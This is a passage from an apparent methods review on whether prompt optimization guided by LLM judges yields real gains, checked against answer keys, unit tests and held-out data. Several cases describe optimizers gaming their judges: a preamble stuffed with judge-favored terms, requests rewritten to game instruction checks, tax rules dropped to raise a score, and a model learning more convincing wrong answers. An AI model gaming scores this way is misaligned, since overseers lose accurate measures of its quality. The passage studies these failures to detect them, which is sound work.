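The useful edits were general rules: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. Lumer and colleagues tested a version of the prompts that kept these rules but removed the answer key. On 100 test tasks, this version gained 0.047 over the baseline, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts. They call it a hand-written recipe and conclude that a person could get most of the gain without a search. But the rules came from the optimized prompts, so the test doesn't show that a person would have thought of them.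 The interval for the recipe's gain, from −0.011 to 0.106, also includes zero.

Another experiment changed the feedback that GEPA's rewriter received. The gain on 120 test tasks averaged 0.075 when the rewriter received separate comments on each part of the reward, and −0.021 when it received a single overall number. This makes sense, because a comment such as "this page does not support the claim" identifies what to fix, unlike a score of 0.6. Lumer and colleagues call the detailed feedback the causal ingredient, but the evidence is too weak for that claim, because each average comes from two runs and one of the single-number runs found no improvement to accept. Scoring each output three times made the two runs more alike but didn't increase the test gain.

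The agent, the rewriter and the judges all came from OpenAI, so the new prompts might have scored higher because they matched preferences the judges share. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from Anthropic and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to tell whether the two gains really differ. Rescoring with a different judge also doesn't test whether the new prompts were selected because of lucky scores.

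#### What the reward leaves open

Every gain in this study is in the reward that GEPA optimized. Programs compute part of that reward. The link and numbering checks use no judge, and the correctness check uses one only for near misses, after searching the text for the stored answer and then counting how many of its distinctive words appear. On 200 test tasks, the link score rose from 0.827 to 0.913, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise in the weighted sum. Nearly all the rest comes from the judges' scores for relevance and support. The correctness score, which comes closest to a check against an answer key, improved on 12 tasks and worsened on 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study shows that the gain holds on new topics, but it leaves open whether the gain would hold on an independent measure of citation quality.

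### Designing the comparison

The inputs should be split by topic, or by whatever else makes them similar. The telephone company might put all questions from one customer on the same side of the split, because a rule learned from a customer's March bill will probably fit the April bill too. In Lumer and colleagues' study, the gain was 0.112 on new questions about training topics and 0.079 on new topics. The difference is within the noise, but it is in the expected direction if familiar topics inflate the gain. Related inputs also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the margin of error should account for the grouping. Lumer and colleagues calculated their interval as if the 500 tasks were unrelated, although the tasks cover only 254 topics. Their conclusion still holds when topics are counted instead, as 166 improved and 80 got worse.

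The data used to choose a prompt can't also be used to measure its gain. This rule is easy to break when several prompts are scored on the test set. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) follows an earlier paper in testing the five prompts that scored best during optimization and reporting the highest test score. As Chen acknowledges, that score is optimistic, because the test set was used to choose the prompt. A team that runs an optimizer three times and deploys the run with the best test score has the same problem. A judge's own prompt also has to be checked on new data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes* (2026), one judge's agreement with human labels fell from 0.555 on the sample used to tune its prompt to 0.350 on held-out cases.

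*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found prompts that gained 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations but nothing on 47 held-out ones. It recommends scoring the baseline on the held-out set before the search begins and releasing a new prompt only if it beats the baseline there. A prompt no better than the baseline will still do so about half the time, so it would be safer to require a gain larger than its margin of error.

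A single optimization run and a good held-out test are enough to show whether one particular prompt is better. To learn whether optimization is worth running on its other tasks, the company needs several runs, because the search is random. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), GEPA's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 5.1 points across runs that differed only in random seed, depending on the task and model. Some settings that had looked disastrous in a single run scored within a few points of the ordinary version when repeated.

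*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between the score of one winning prompt and the expected performance of the procedure that produced it. The method splits a fresh pool of inputs many times, each time weighting a fixed shortlist of prompts by their scores on one part and evaluating them on the other. This keeps selection separate from evaluation within each split while using every input for both. But in the main experiments the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts scoring 0.70 and 0.80 would get weights of about 0.48 and 0.52, so the estimate is close to the expected performance of a random pick from the shortlist, whereas most teams deploy the top scorer. The method also assumes that the search for prompts is finished, so it can't replace running the optimizer again.

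Finally, evaluators should run both prompts on the same held-out inputs and analyze the difference in score on each input. This removes the variation caused by some inputs being harder than others. With the standard deviations in Lumer and colleagues' study, testing each prompt on its own set of inputs would require each set to be about 1.6 times as large to give the same precision.

Even with pairing, 24 inputs are too few for most decisions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples. At the variability Lumer and colleagues observed, it takes about 130 paired inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.079. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh inputs removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error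 from 15.5 points to 5.7. A sample of 64 is enough to expose a false gain of 20 points, but they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred inputs.

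## Checking gains against answer keys

Testing a prompt on new inputs shows whether it was selected by luck, but the judge can still make the same mistakes when scoring them. When a task has definite answers, a team can check for those mistakes by comparing the outputs with an answer key that wasn't used in the optimization.

### The hidden-answer design

Zhou uses the cleanest version of this check. Adapted to prompts, it has five steps:

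1. Set aside some inputs with known answers, and keep those answers from the judge, the rewriter and the optimizer.
2. Optimize on other inputs, using only the judge's scores.
3. Run the baseline and the optimized version on the inputs from step 1 and save the outputs.
4. Have the judge score the saved outputs, and separately compare each final answer with the key.
5. Repeat the optimization from the same starting point, but reward exact matches with the training answers instead of the judge's approval.

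Step 4 provides the accuracy and acceptance rates needed to split the pass rate into substance and appeal. The judge and the answer key score the same outputs, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a disagreement between them. The system under test must also not have access to the answers.

Step 5 is a control. If optimizing against exact match raises accuracy and optimizing against the judge does not, the judge's scores misdirected the search. If neither raises accuracy, the optimizer may have had no real improvement to find, in which case a better judge would have prevented the false gain but not raised accuracy.

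### A model whose errors became more convincing

Zhou applied this design to the math model that learned from its own verdicts, which involved training rather than prompt rewriting. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model reply in a short fixed format and switched off its longer reasoning.

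The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, averaged over three runs on 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. The wrong answers that the judge passed after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had passed before training, so a check for excessive length would have missed them.

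In the control comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points but left accuracy flat. Training on exact match raised accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the pass rate. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the inflated pass rate. The 3-point gain also shows that little real improvement was available under these conditions, even with perfect feedback.

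The inflation doesn't always happen. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the model and the judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. It didn't rise in the other two, so a single run could have led to either conclusion.

A natural response is to rescore the outputs with a different judge. Zhou did this without any further training:

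| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B's verdicts had shaped that training. Requiring all three families to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected from independent errors. When the three-judge panel supplied the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which took no part in that training, went from accepting 56% to 85%. So when a gain holds up under a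 judge from another company, as it did for Lumer and colleagues' research agent, it isn't peculiar to one judge, but it may still come from errors that many judges miss.

### How accuracy limits the gap

Subtracting accuracy $A$ from the pass rate shows why the judge–truth gap can't exceed the share of wrong outputs:

$$p - A = (1-A)\,F - A\,(1-T) \le 1 - A.$$

Accepting wrong outputs raises the judge's pass rate relative to accuracy, and rejecting correct ones lowers it. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of outputs that are wrong, which happens when the judge accepts everything.

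Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap after training in several settings. The ceilings use accuracy before training, which is reasonable here because accuracy barely changed.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, short answers, 4B model | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Math, short answers, 8B model | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Math, with reasoning, 4B model | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
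| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap between pass rate and accuracy came close to its ceiling when accuracy was low, but it can stay well below it. On harder competition problems, the 4B model with reasoning got 64% right, and its gap before any training was 0.086, about a quarter of the ceiling. The judge's initial strictness also affects how much the gap grows. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both model and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and training widened the gap less.

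Zhou therefore suggests ranking tasks by risk before optimizing, based on the share of all baseline outputs that are wrong but that the judge accepts. This is the false acceptance rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are wrong, which is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, for the telephone company's baseline prompt. The team needs labels for a sample of baseline outputs to calculate this but doesn't need to run the optimizer.

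High accuracy limits how far a judge's score can overstate it, but a small gain in that score can still be false. If a prompt gets 95% of bills right, the judge's score can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points. If the next rewrite raises the judge's score by 2 points, the whole gain could come from answers that appeal more to the judge without being more accurate.

### Making the judge answer first

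Zhou found that a judge told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before any comparison and could accept only a matching answer. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave almost the same result on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

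A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. So if it solves a share $s$ of the problems that the model got wrong, then

$$F \le 1 - s.$$

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems when it worked them out, so the limit is about 7%. The judge's own solutions serve as the answer key, so the check is only as reliable as those solutions. The telephone company's judge could similarly calculate the amount due from the bill before reading the reply.

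Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence, but a higher output limit and reasoning may also contribute. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the independent solver could write 2,048 and had reasoning switched on.

The method also requires a judge that can do the task and an answer that a program can match. On programming problems, the method reduced the gap for an 8B judge but increased it for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. When Zhou used the independent check as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed about the same.

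Wahi found a smaller effect of order in a judge that rated code in 54 software directories. Four rewrites of the rubric brought no improvement, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five directories in a single run, although reruns in Wahi's work usually changed results by no more than one case.

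### Selection without training

False gains can also appear when the model's weights don't change. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then kept one that the judge accepted, if there was one. Hidden unit tests served as the answer key. Compared with taking a single solution, this raised the share the judge accepted from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

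Zhou found a similar pattern on 30 competition math problems with exact answers. With 16 candidates per problem, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by 35 points. This estimate is rough because about a third of the candidates had no readable final answer.

The judge's instructions also had a large effect. On the same programming solutions, with 16 to choose from, a Llama judge's pass rate was 11 points below the true rate under strict instructions and 72 points above it under lenient ones.

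These experiments are closer to prompt optimization than training is, but they still give the optimizer more freedom than prompt optimization does. Picking the best of 16 answers involves a separate choice for each question, so the choice can exploit any error that happens to earn a high score from the judge on that question. A prompt has to work on all inputs, so it can exploit only weaknesses in the judge that recur across them, such as a bias toward certain phrases.

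### A rewritten prompt that gained only vocabulary

The rewritten prompt from Wahi's production work exploited that. The system reviewed contract clauses, and each case included a human reviewer's decision, the passage the reviewer had flagged and a written reason. Programs checked the system's decision and flagged passage, while a language-model judge checked whether its reason meant the same as the reviewer's. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored, which produced the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% with no change in precision.

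This judge was given the reviewer's reason, so having a reference answer doesn't guarantee that a judge won't be swayed by an explanation's appeal. The judge may also have been too strict before the rewrite. In another case, Wahi describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If many of the early failures were like that, the preamble mostly got the judge to accept sound explanations it had rejected before. That would be less harmful than making bad explanations persuasive, but the score would be just as misleading about whether the system had improved.

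The evidence for this case is thin. Wahi gives no before-and-after precision figures. The suites that score written reasons have at most 19 cases each, and no total of 19 or fewer can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. So unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two percentages seem to come from different sets of cases.

Wahi found another gap when tuning the prompt of the judge that rates code. The tuned judge agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If it did equally well on those 15 in the full run, it agreed on about 41% of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is the obvious explanation. But senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labeled the other 39, so some of the drop could come from that model's mistakes.

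The report is one author's account of internal systems, based on a single model family and mostly small suites and single-run results. It shows that these failures happen in real prompt optimization, but not how often.

### Label-free optimizers that raised accuracy

Other studies found gains in accuracy when a judge guided the search. None of those below reports the judge's scores for the baseline and final prompts alongside the prompts' accuracy, so they don't show what share of a judge-scored gain the accuracy gain represents.

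Singhal and colleagues tested their pairwise optimizer, PrefPO, on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems with fixed answers. GPT-4o did the tasks, and GPT-5 compared the outputs and rewrote the prompts. In the label-free runs, GPT-5 didn't see the correct answers. The table gives accuracy on test questions, averaged over ten runs for the optimized prompts.

| Task | Existing zero-shot prompt | Optimized without labels | Optimized with labels | Gain without labels (points) |
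|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.917 | +22.7 |
| Object counting | 0.748 | 0.971 | 0.978 | +22.3 |
| Sports understanding | 0.772 | 0.966 | 0.969 | +19.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.644 | 0.807 | 0.915 | +16.3 |
| Disambiguation | 0.548 | 0.677 | 0.818 | +12.9 |
| Translation errors | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.735 | +6.1 |
| Formal fallacies | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.919 | +5.7 |
| Causal judgment | 0.722 | 0.764 | 0.761 | +4.2 |
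| Movie recommendation | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.859 | +4.2 |

Accuracy rose on every task, and on six of the nine the label-free result was within 1.5 points of the labeled one. But two features of the experiment weaken this as evidence for the judge. One of the two starting prompts already included an instruction to think step by step, and that instruction alone may account for much of the gain over the zero-shot prompt. An existing prompt with three worked examples averaged 0.829 across the nine tasks, compared with 0.839 for the label-free runs. Singhal and colleagues also describe choosing the final prompt for these tasks by its accuracy on a labeled validation set, and they mention no exception for the label-free runs. If they did this throughout, that step could have removed prompts that the judge rated highly but that were less accurate.

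Their other test used IFEval-Hard, 148 instruction-following requests that GPT-4o sometimes fails. The optimizer rewrote each request separately instead of improving one task prompt for many inputs. GPT-4o met all the requirements in 39.9% of single attempts with the original wording. The average pass rate over 20 attempts per rewritten request was 91.5% for PrefPO and 92.7% for TextGrad. These two averages are probably somewhat inflated because the team chose each final wording by its pass rate over 20 attempts, apparently using the same automatic checks.

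Many of the rewritten requests also passed by adding restrictions. For example, one asked for exactly 65 sentences when the original asked for at least 50. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's for gaming the criteria in this way. People didn't check the flags, and the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests, so the difference between the optimizers is more reliable than either rate. The gain in the pass rate can still be real when a prompt is flagged, since 65 sentences meets a minimum of 50, but the user may get less freedom or a worse text in ways that the automatic checks can't detect.

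Wu and colleagues test more clearly how well a prompt can be chosen without labels. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer started with 20 prompts per task and picked the tournament winner. Llama-3.3-70B did the tasks, wrote the prompts and judged the outputs. Wu and colleagues then chose the prompt from the same candidates that had the highest accuracy on labeled development questions. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for 14 of their 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

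| Task | No added instructions | Judge's choice | Choice using labels | Gain from judge's choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 0.766 | 0.942 | 0.979 | +17.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.434 | 0.598 | 0.712 | +16.4 |
| Tracking seven objects | 0.499 | 0.641 | 0.662 | +14.2 |
| Tracking five objects | 0.695 | 0.796 | 0.847 | +10.1 |
| Disambiguation | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.740 | +4.0 |
| Tracking three objects | 0.890 | 0.930 | 0.946 | +4.0 |
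| Navigation | 0.869 | 0.900 | 0.890 | +3.1 |
| Penguins | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.933 | +2.2 |
| Causal judgment | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.680 | +2.0 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.809 | +1.9 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 0.823 | 0.840 | 0.874 | +1.7 |
| Formal fallacies | 0.739 | 0.744 | 0.754 | +0.5 |
| Translation errors | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.695 | −1.7 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 0.739 | 0.711 | 0.733 | −2.8 |

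The judge's choices gained an average of 5.2 points on these tasks, compared with 7.5 for the choices that used labels. Four tasks account for most of that average, and many of the other changes are small enough to be noise.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, relied even less on data. Their method keeps a rewritten prompt if a judge prefers its outputs on three questions, and repeats this ten times. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the outputs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new prompts. Compared with a standard instruction to reason step by step, the final prompts gained 2.0 points on graduate-level science questions, 1.6 on hard math, 1.7 on detecting false statements, 4.2 on resolving pronouns and 7.5 on following directions. Each figure averages three runs and has no margin of error, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The method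 performed about as well as the best label-using optimizer in the comparison and cost around 15 cents per task.

The gains were less consistent when Wu and colleagues ran this method with Llama-3.3-70B. The method raised accuracy by 22 points on geometric shapes and by 5 on web of lies, but lowered it by 6 points on tracking three objects and by 4 on translation errors. On most other tasks, accuracy moved by less than 3 points. Wu and colleagues were comparing the method with their own optimizer, but they had no obvious reason to weaken it on only some tasks.

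### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the tasks in the prompt studies left less room for false gains, because baseline accuracy was higher than the 20% in Zhou's experiment. But that alone doesn't explain the results, because a low baseline leaves room for real gains too. Two of the three largest gains from the judge's choice in the Prompt Duel Optimizer came on the tasks with the lowest baselines.

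It seems to matter more whether the optimizer can easily find a real improvement. Zhou's model had to answer without reasoning at length, and even training on the correct answers added only 3 points. When allowed to reason, the same model got more than 80% right on a similar set of problems. A prompt optimizer can often make that kind of change by adding one instruction. This explanation fits the evidence best, but testing it would require running the same judge and optimizer on tasks where a better prompt can help and tasks where it can't.

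A judge stronger than the model doing the task can help but isn't necessary, since the Llama and GPT-4o-mini experiments produced gains with the same model in both roles. But the judge does need to recognize the better answer. When two prompts led to different answers about geometric shapes, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 85% on web of lies and 89% on tracking seven objects. Wu and colleagues replaced Llama as the judge with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which picked correctly 87% of the time on geometric shapes and at least 98% on the other two tasks.

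Singhal and colleagues' results also suggest that a judge's mistakes do the most harm when optimization could improve scores a lot. Label-free optimization fell well behind on disambiguation, geometric shapes and movie recommendation, where labels helped considerably and GPT-5 by itself scored between 72% and 82%. On causal judgment GPT-5 scored only 71%, but optimization gained about 4 points with or without labels, so its mistakes did little harm. Sports understanding doesn't fit the pattern, since GPT-5 scored 78% and the label-free runs still gained 19 points.

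Some of the gains credited to judges may come from the rewriter. In a separate test on geometric shapes, Wu and colleagues took 20 prompts of known accuracy and had the Llama judge choose among them. Its top choice usually ranked between sixth and eighth, while a random pick would average between tenth and eleventh. Yet in the main experiment, the judge's choice on this task beat using no instructions by 16 points. Most of the generated prompts were probably better than no instructions, so even a poor choice among them produced a gain. Singhal and colleagues likewise found that upgrading the rewriter from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 11.5 points on IFEval-Hard, while upgrading the judge added 6.1. A simple way to measure the judge's contribution is to compare the winning prompt with a random candidate from the same search.

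Pairwise comparison may also protect against false gains, but the evidence is indirect. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it picked better prompts than pointwise scoring in seven of eight comparisons, but the final measure was another judge's rating against a reference answer, not exact match. PrefPO's lower rate of gaming is also consistent with a benefit from pairwise judging, but PrefPO differs from TextGrad in other ways, such as rewriting only the losing prompt. On multiple-choice tasks, a pairwise judge has an advantage when the two answers differ, because one of them may be right. When the answers agree, the judge can compare only the reasoning, and its choices become less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that giving those choices less weight generally led to more accurate prompts.

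Choosing the final prompt with labels has the most direct support, because Wu and colleagues changed only that step. The change added an average of 2.2 points, but more than a third of the total gain came from the geometric shapes task, where the judge was weakest. The gain on most other tasks was small. *UPA* (2026) also separates the search from the final choice, but it uses a judge's pairwise comparisons for both, so it can't correct a judge preference that affects both stages. A team with only a few hundred labels may benefit from using some of them for the final choice, as long as it measures the gain on separate labels.

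### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can contain errors, and their effect depends on whether they favor one prompt. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is wrong on a random share $\varepsilon$ of them. Measured accuracy is then $A(1-\varepsilon) + (1-A)\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{true gain}.$$

With 5% of the labels wrong, a true gain of 10 points measures as 9 points on average. Random errors make a gain look smaller, but they don't make an improvement look like a loss unless more than half the labels are wrong.

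Systematic errors in an answer key can make a real gain look like a loss. Suppose the key comes from the telephone company's records, which leave out a refund on 10 of 100 bills. The baseline prompt ignores refunds and gets 2 of those 10 bills right, while the new prompt subtracts them and gets 8 right. If every wrong answer is the amount before the refund, scoring against the key gives the baseline 8 correct answers and the new prompt 2, so a gain of 6 points is recorded as a loss of 6 points.

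Wahi describes an optimizer that acted on an error of this kind. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels searched for a particular piece of text and marked a clause as compliant when the text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law in its jurisdiction required but was labeled compliant, so the system lost points for correctly reporting the omission. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job. In another suite, the answer key listed an ordinary period as a fatal violation that the system had to flag.

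Scoring against a key can also fail a correct answer because of its form. In the suites that checked quoted passages, an answer passed only if the words it shared with the reviewer's passage made up at least half of all the distinct words in the two. Systems that quoted only the important sentence, or replaced routine text with an ellipsis, could fail even though a human reader would have accepted the answer. In another of Wahi's runs, a new prompt asked for a list where the scoring program expected a different structure, so the program crashed on answers whose content was correct.

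Singhal and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 9.2% on object counting, compared with 74.8% for the weaker GPT-4o, because of the format of its answers. A prompt that fixed the format would appear to improve GPT-5's counting. That gain would be real if another program had to read the output, because the program would need the correct format, but it would be mostly an artifact of the scoring if a person read it.

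Scoring programs can also score unreadable output too highly. In an early version of Wahi's system for tuning a judge, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These constant 3s had an average error of 0.92 against the human ratings, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's scores, so the optimizer chose the broken prompt.

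The team should therefore count unreadable outputs separately for each prompt and check a sample of the answers scored wrong against the key. To see whether label errors distort the gain, it only needs to recheck the questions where the two prompts' answers differ, because an error in the key doesn't change the gain when the answers are the same. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer can decide which one is right.

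## Checking gains with unit tests and other programs

A program can check responses to tasks that have too many right answers for an answer key. For example, countless programs can sort a list correctly, but a test can run any of them and compare its output with the sorted list. A program can also check a document's structure, such as whether each table cell is under the right header, and whether a response follows a required format, such as a word limit.

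These checks matter most when another program uses the output. Suppose the telephone company's model must return the amount and due date as a JSON object (text with named fields) so that the billing software can file them. The software can't use a reply that has the right amount in the wrong format, even though a lenient grader with an answer key would mark it correct.

### Running the check

As with an answer key, the tests must stay hidden, and both prompts should run on the same held-out inputs. Both prompts should also use the same model, temperature, output limit and number of attempts.

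Hiding the tests is harder when the model is a coding agent that can search files, because a software project's history may contain the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) delete the history before the agent starts and remove links to the original change from the task description.

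Unreadable outputs again need a separate count. *SkillAxe* (2026) keeps one by splitting the pass rate:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{coverage} \times \text{quality}.$$

Coverage is the share of tasks with an output that can be graded, and quality is the pass rate among those outputs. The study refines skill files, which are written guides that an agent loads before a task. Quality was 57.1% both with the refined files and with no file, so the whole gain came from coverage. That is still a real gain, because the agent crashed less and finished more tasks, but it gives no sign that the finished work got better. (Nor does it rule that out. The extra tasks with gradable output may have been harder ones, which would pull quality down.)

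### A loop that made tables worse

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used a program to check whether a judge could guide improvement. The table-recognition loop revises one output at a time and doesn't produce a reusable prompt, so its numbers don't transfer directly to prompt optimization.

The task was to turn a picture of a table into HTML. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version. The same model then judged that version against the picture, without seeing the correct table, and returned a score from 0 to 100 and a list of up to five errors. It then wrote a new version from the picture, the previous version and the list. After seven revisions there were eight versions of each table. Kim ran this on 476 financial tables from the FinTabNet dataset and 272 tables from OmniDocBench, which mixes academic papers, textbooks,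 newspapers and handwritten notes.

After the loop finished, a program compared every version with the correct table using a measure called TEDS. TEDS treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and scores similarity by how many edits it takes to turn one tree into the other, with 1 meaning identical. It always gives the same score for the same pair of tables.

On the financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, and 44% of that drop came with the first revision. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On the mixed documents, the average rose by 0.002, indistinguishable from no change, but 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better. Similarity fell by more than 0.10 on 11.8% of the financial tables and 4.4% of the tables in the mixed documents.

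The loop did produce better versions along the way. The table below shows how much each rule for choosing among the eight versions would have gained over keeping the first.

| Version kept | Financial tables | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
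| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Most similar to the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On the financial tables, picking the version the judge scored highest did no better than picking at random when ties were broken randomly. Breaking ties in favor of the earliest version helped, but later versions tended to be worse, so that rule would help even if the scores carried no information. On the mixed documents, picking by judge score achieved at most a little over a quarter of the available improvement.

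Part of the problem was that the judge often gave differing versions the same score. It tied 49% of such pairs on the financial tables and 38% on the mixed documents. Among pairs that differed by at least 0.05 in similarity, it still tied 42% and 24%, respectively. But finer scores didn't help. Judges from OpenAI and Anthropic tied far less often, yet their rankings had almost no relation to similarity, or a negative one. Pairwise comparison did no better than chance either. When Kim had the original judge score the same 312 outputs three times, only 69% got the same score each time.

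A more cautious loop would accept a revision only if its score beat the current version's by some margin. On the financial tables, no margin improved on the first version. On the mixed documents, a margin of 20 points gained 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

#### What did the damage

To test whether the judge's list of errors caused the loss, Kim removed the list and gave the model only its previous version and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 financial tables completed both ways, the average loss was the same to within 0.0001, so asking for an improvement was enough to make the model rewrite parts that were already right.

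Kim also told the model to keep the previous version unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. Kim tested this instruction without judge feedback, starting both conditions from the same first versions. It didn't raise average quality, but it cut severe losses from 17 to 4 on the 476 financial tables and from 6 to 2 on the mixed documents, where the difference could be due to chance.

The fall from 0.792 to 0.772 on the financial tables comes from one run of unconstrained revision and may not be typical. In later reruns, the average loss was 0.003 or less.

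Some of the measured loss may also reflect a disagreement about style. In one example, the first version placed a section label in an ordinary cell, as the dataset does. The judge criticized this for obscuring the hierarchy, so the model stretched the label across the full width of the table. Kim classified 48 of the judge's criticisms by hand and found that 34 contradicted the correct table. Of these, 28 would have required a different markup convention, and only 4 referred to something that wasn't in the picture. Kim didn't ask people whether the revised tables had become harder to use.

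#### What carries over to prompts

A prompt optimizer doesn't need as accurate a judge as this loop did, because it compares average scores over many inputs, and averaging reduces random scoring errors. A consistent preference, such as the one for stretched section labels, would still distort the comparison.

The results also depended on how much there was to improve. Kim tried five other models as the writer, on 100 tables each. A model with poor first versions gained about 0.09 from the loop, and the judge's picks for it beat random ones, while a model with good first versions lost about 0.06. Similarly, most of the gains from the label-free prompt optimizers discussed earlier came from a few tasks where a better prompt made a large difference. Kim limits the conclusions to loops of this kind and excludes tasks with verifiable answers, such as code with unit tests.

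### Requirements that the score leaves out

A task prompt usually states several requirements, and the optimizer's score may cover only one. Han and Kim (a different Kim) checked what happens to the rest in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026). They preregistered their hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs. They rewarded the optimizers for matching stored answers or for following instructions that a program could check, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the results.

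Han and Kim ran GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2, an optimizer that proposes instructions and models which ones will score well. Each optimizer ran three times on each of three tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts. For the two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the baseline prompt required four things besides a correct answer:

- a single JSON object and nothing else
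- on HotpotQA, citations that name only paragraphs in the supplied text
- the word "UNANSWERABLE" when the text doesn't contain the answer
- an answer of at most 20 words

Han and Kim used programs to check every requirement. For each requirement, they counted the inputs where the optimized prompt violated it and the baseline did not, subtracted the inputs where the optimized prompt fixed a baseline violation, and divided by the total number of inputs. They also ran the baseline twice to see how often outputs changed when the prompt stayed the same. New violations between those two runs never exceeded 0.7%, so larger changes were unlikely to be noise.

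All three optimizers broke requirements by the criterion set in advance. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the rate of invalid citations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points, while the share of exactly right answers rose by 21 to 34 points. The optimizers appeared to have improved accuracy by making citations worse.

The optimized prompts made the model reason in writing before producing the JSON object, but the study capped outputs at 200 tokens. Many responses hit the cap before reaching the object, and the preregistered rule counted an output with no readable object as a violation of every content requirement. Such failures accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. Han and Kim then reran the same prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

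| HotpotQA, average of three runs | Output cap | Baseline | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
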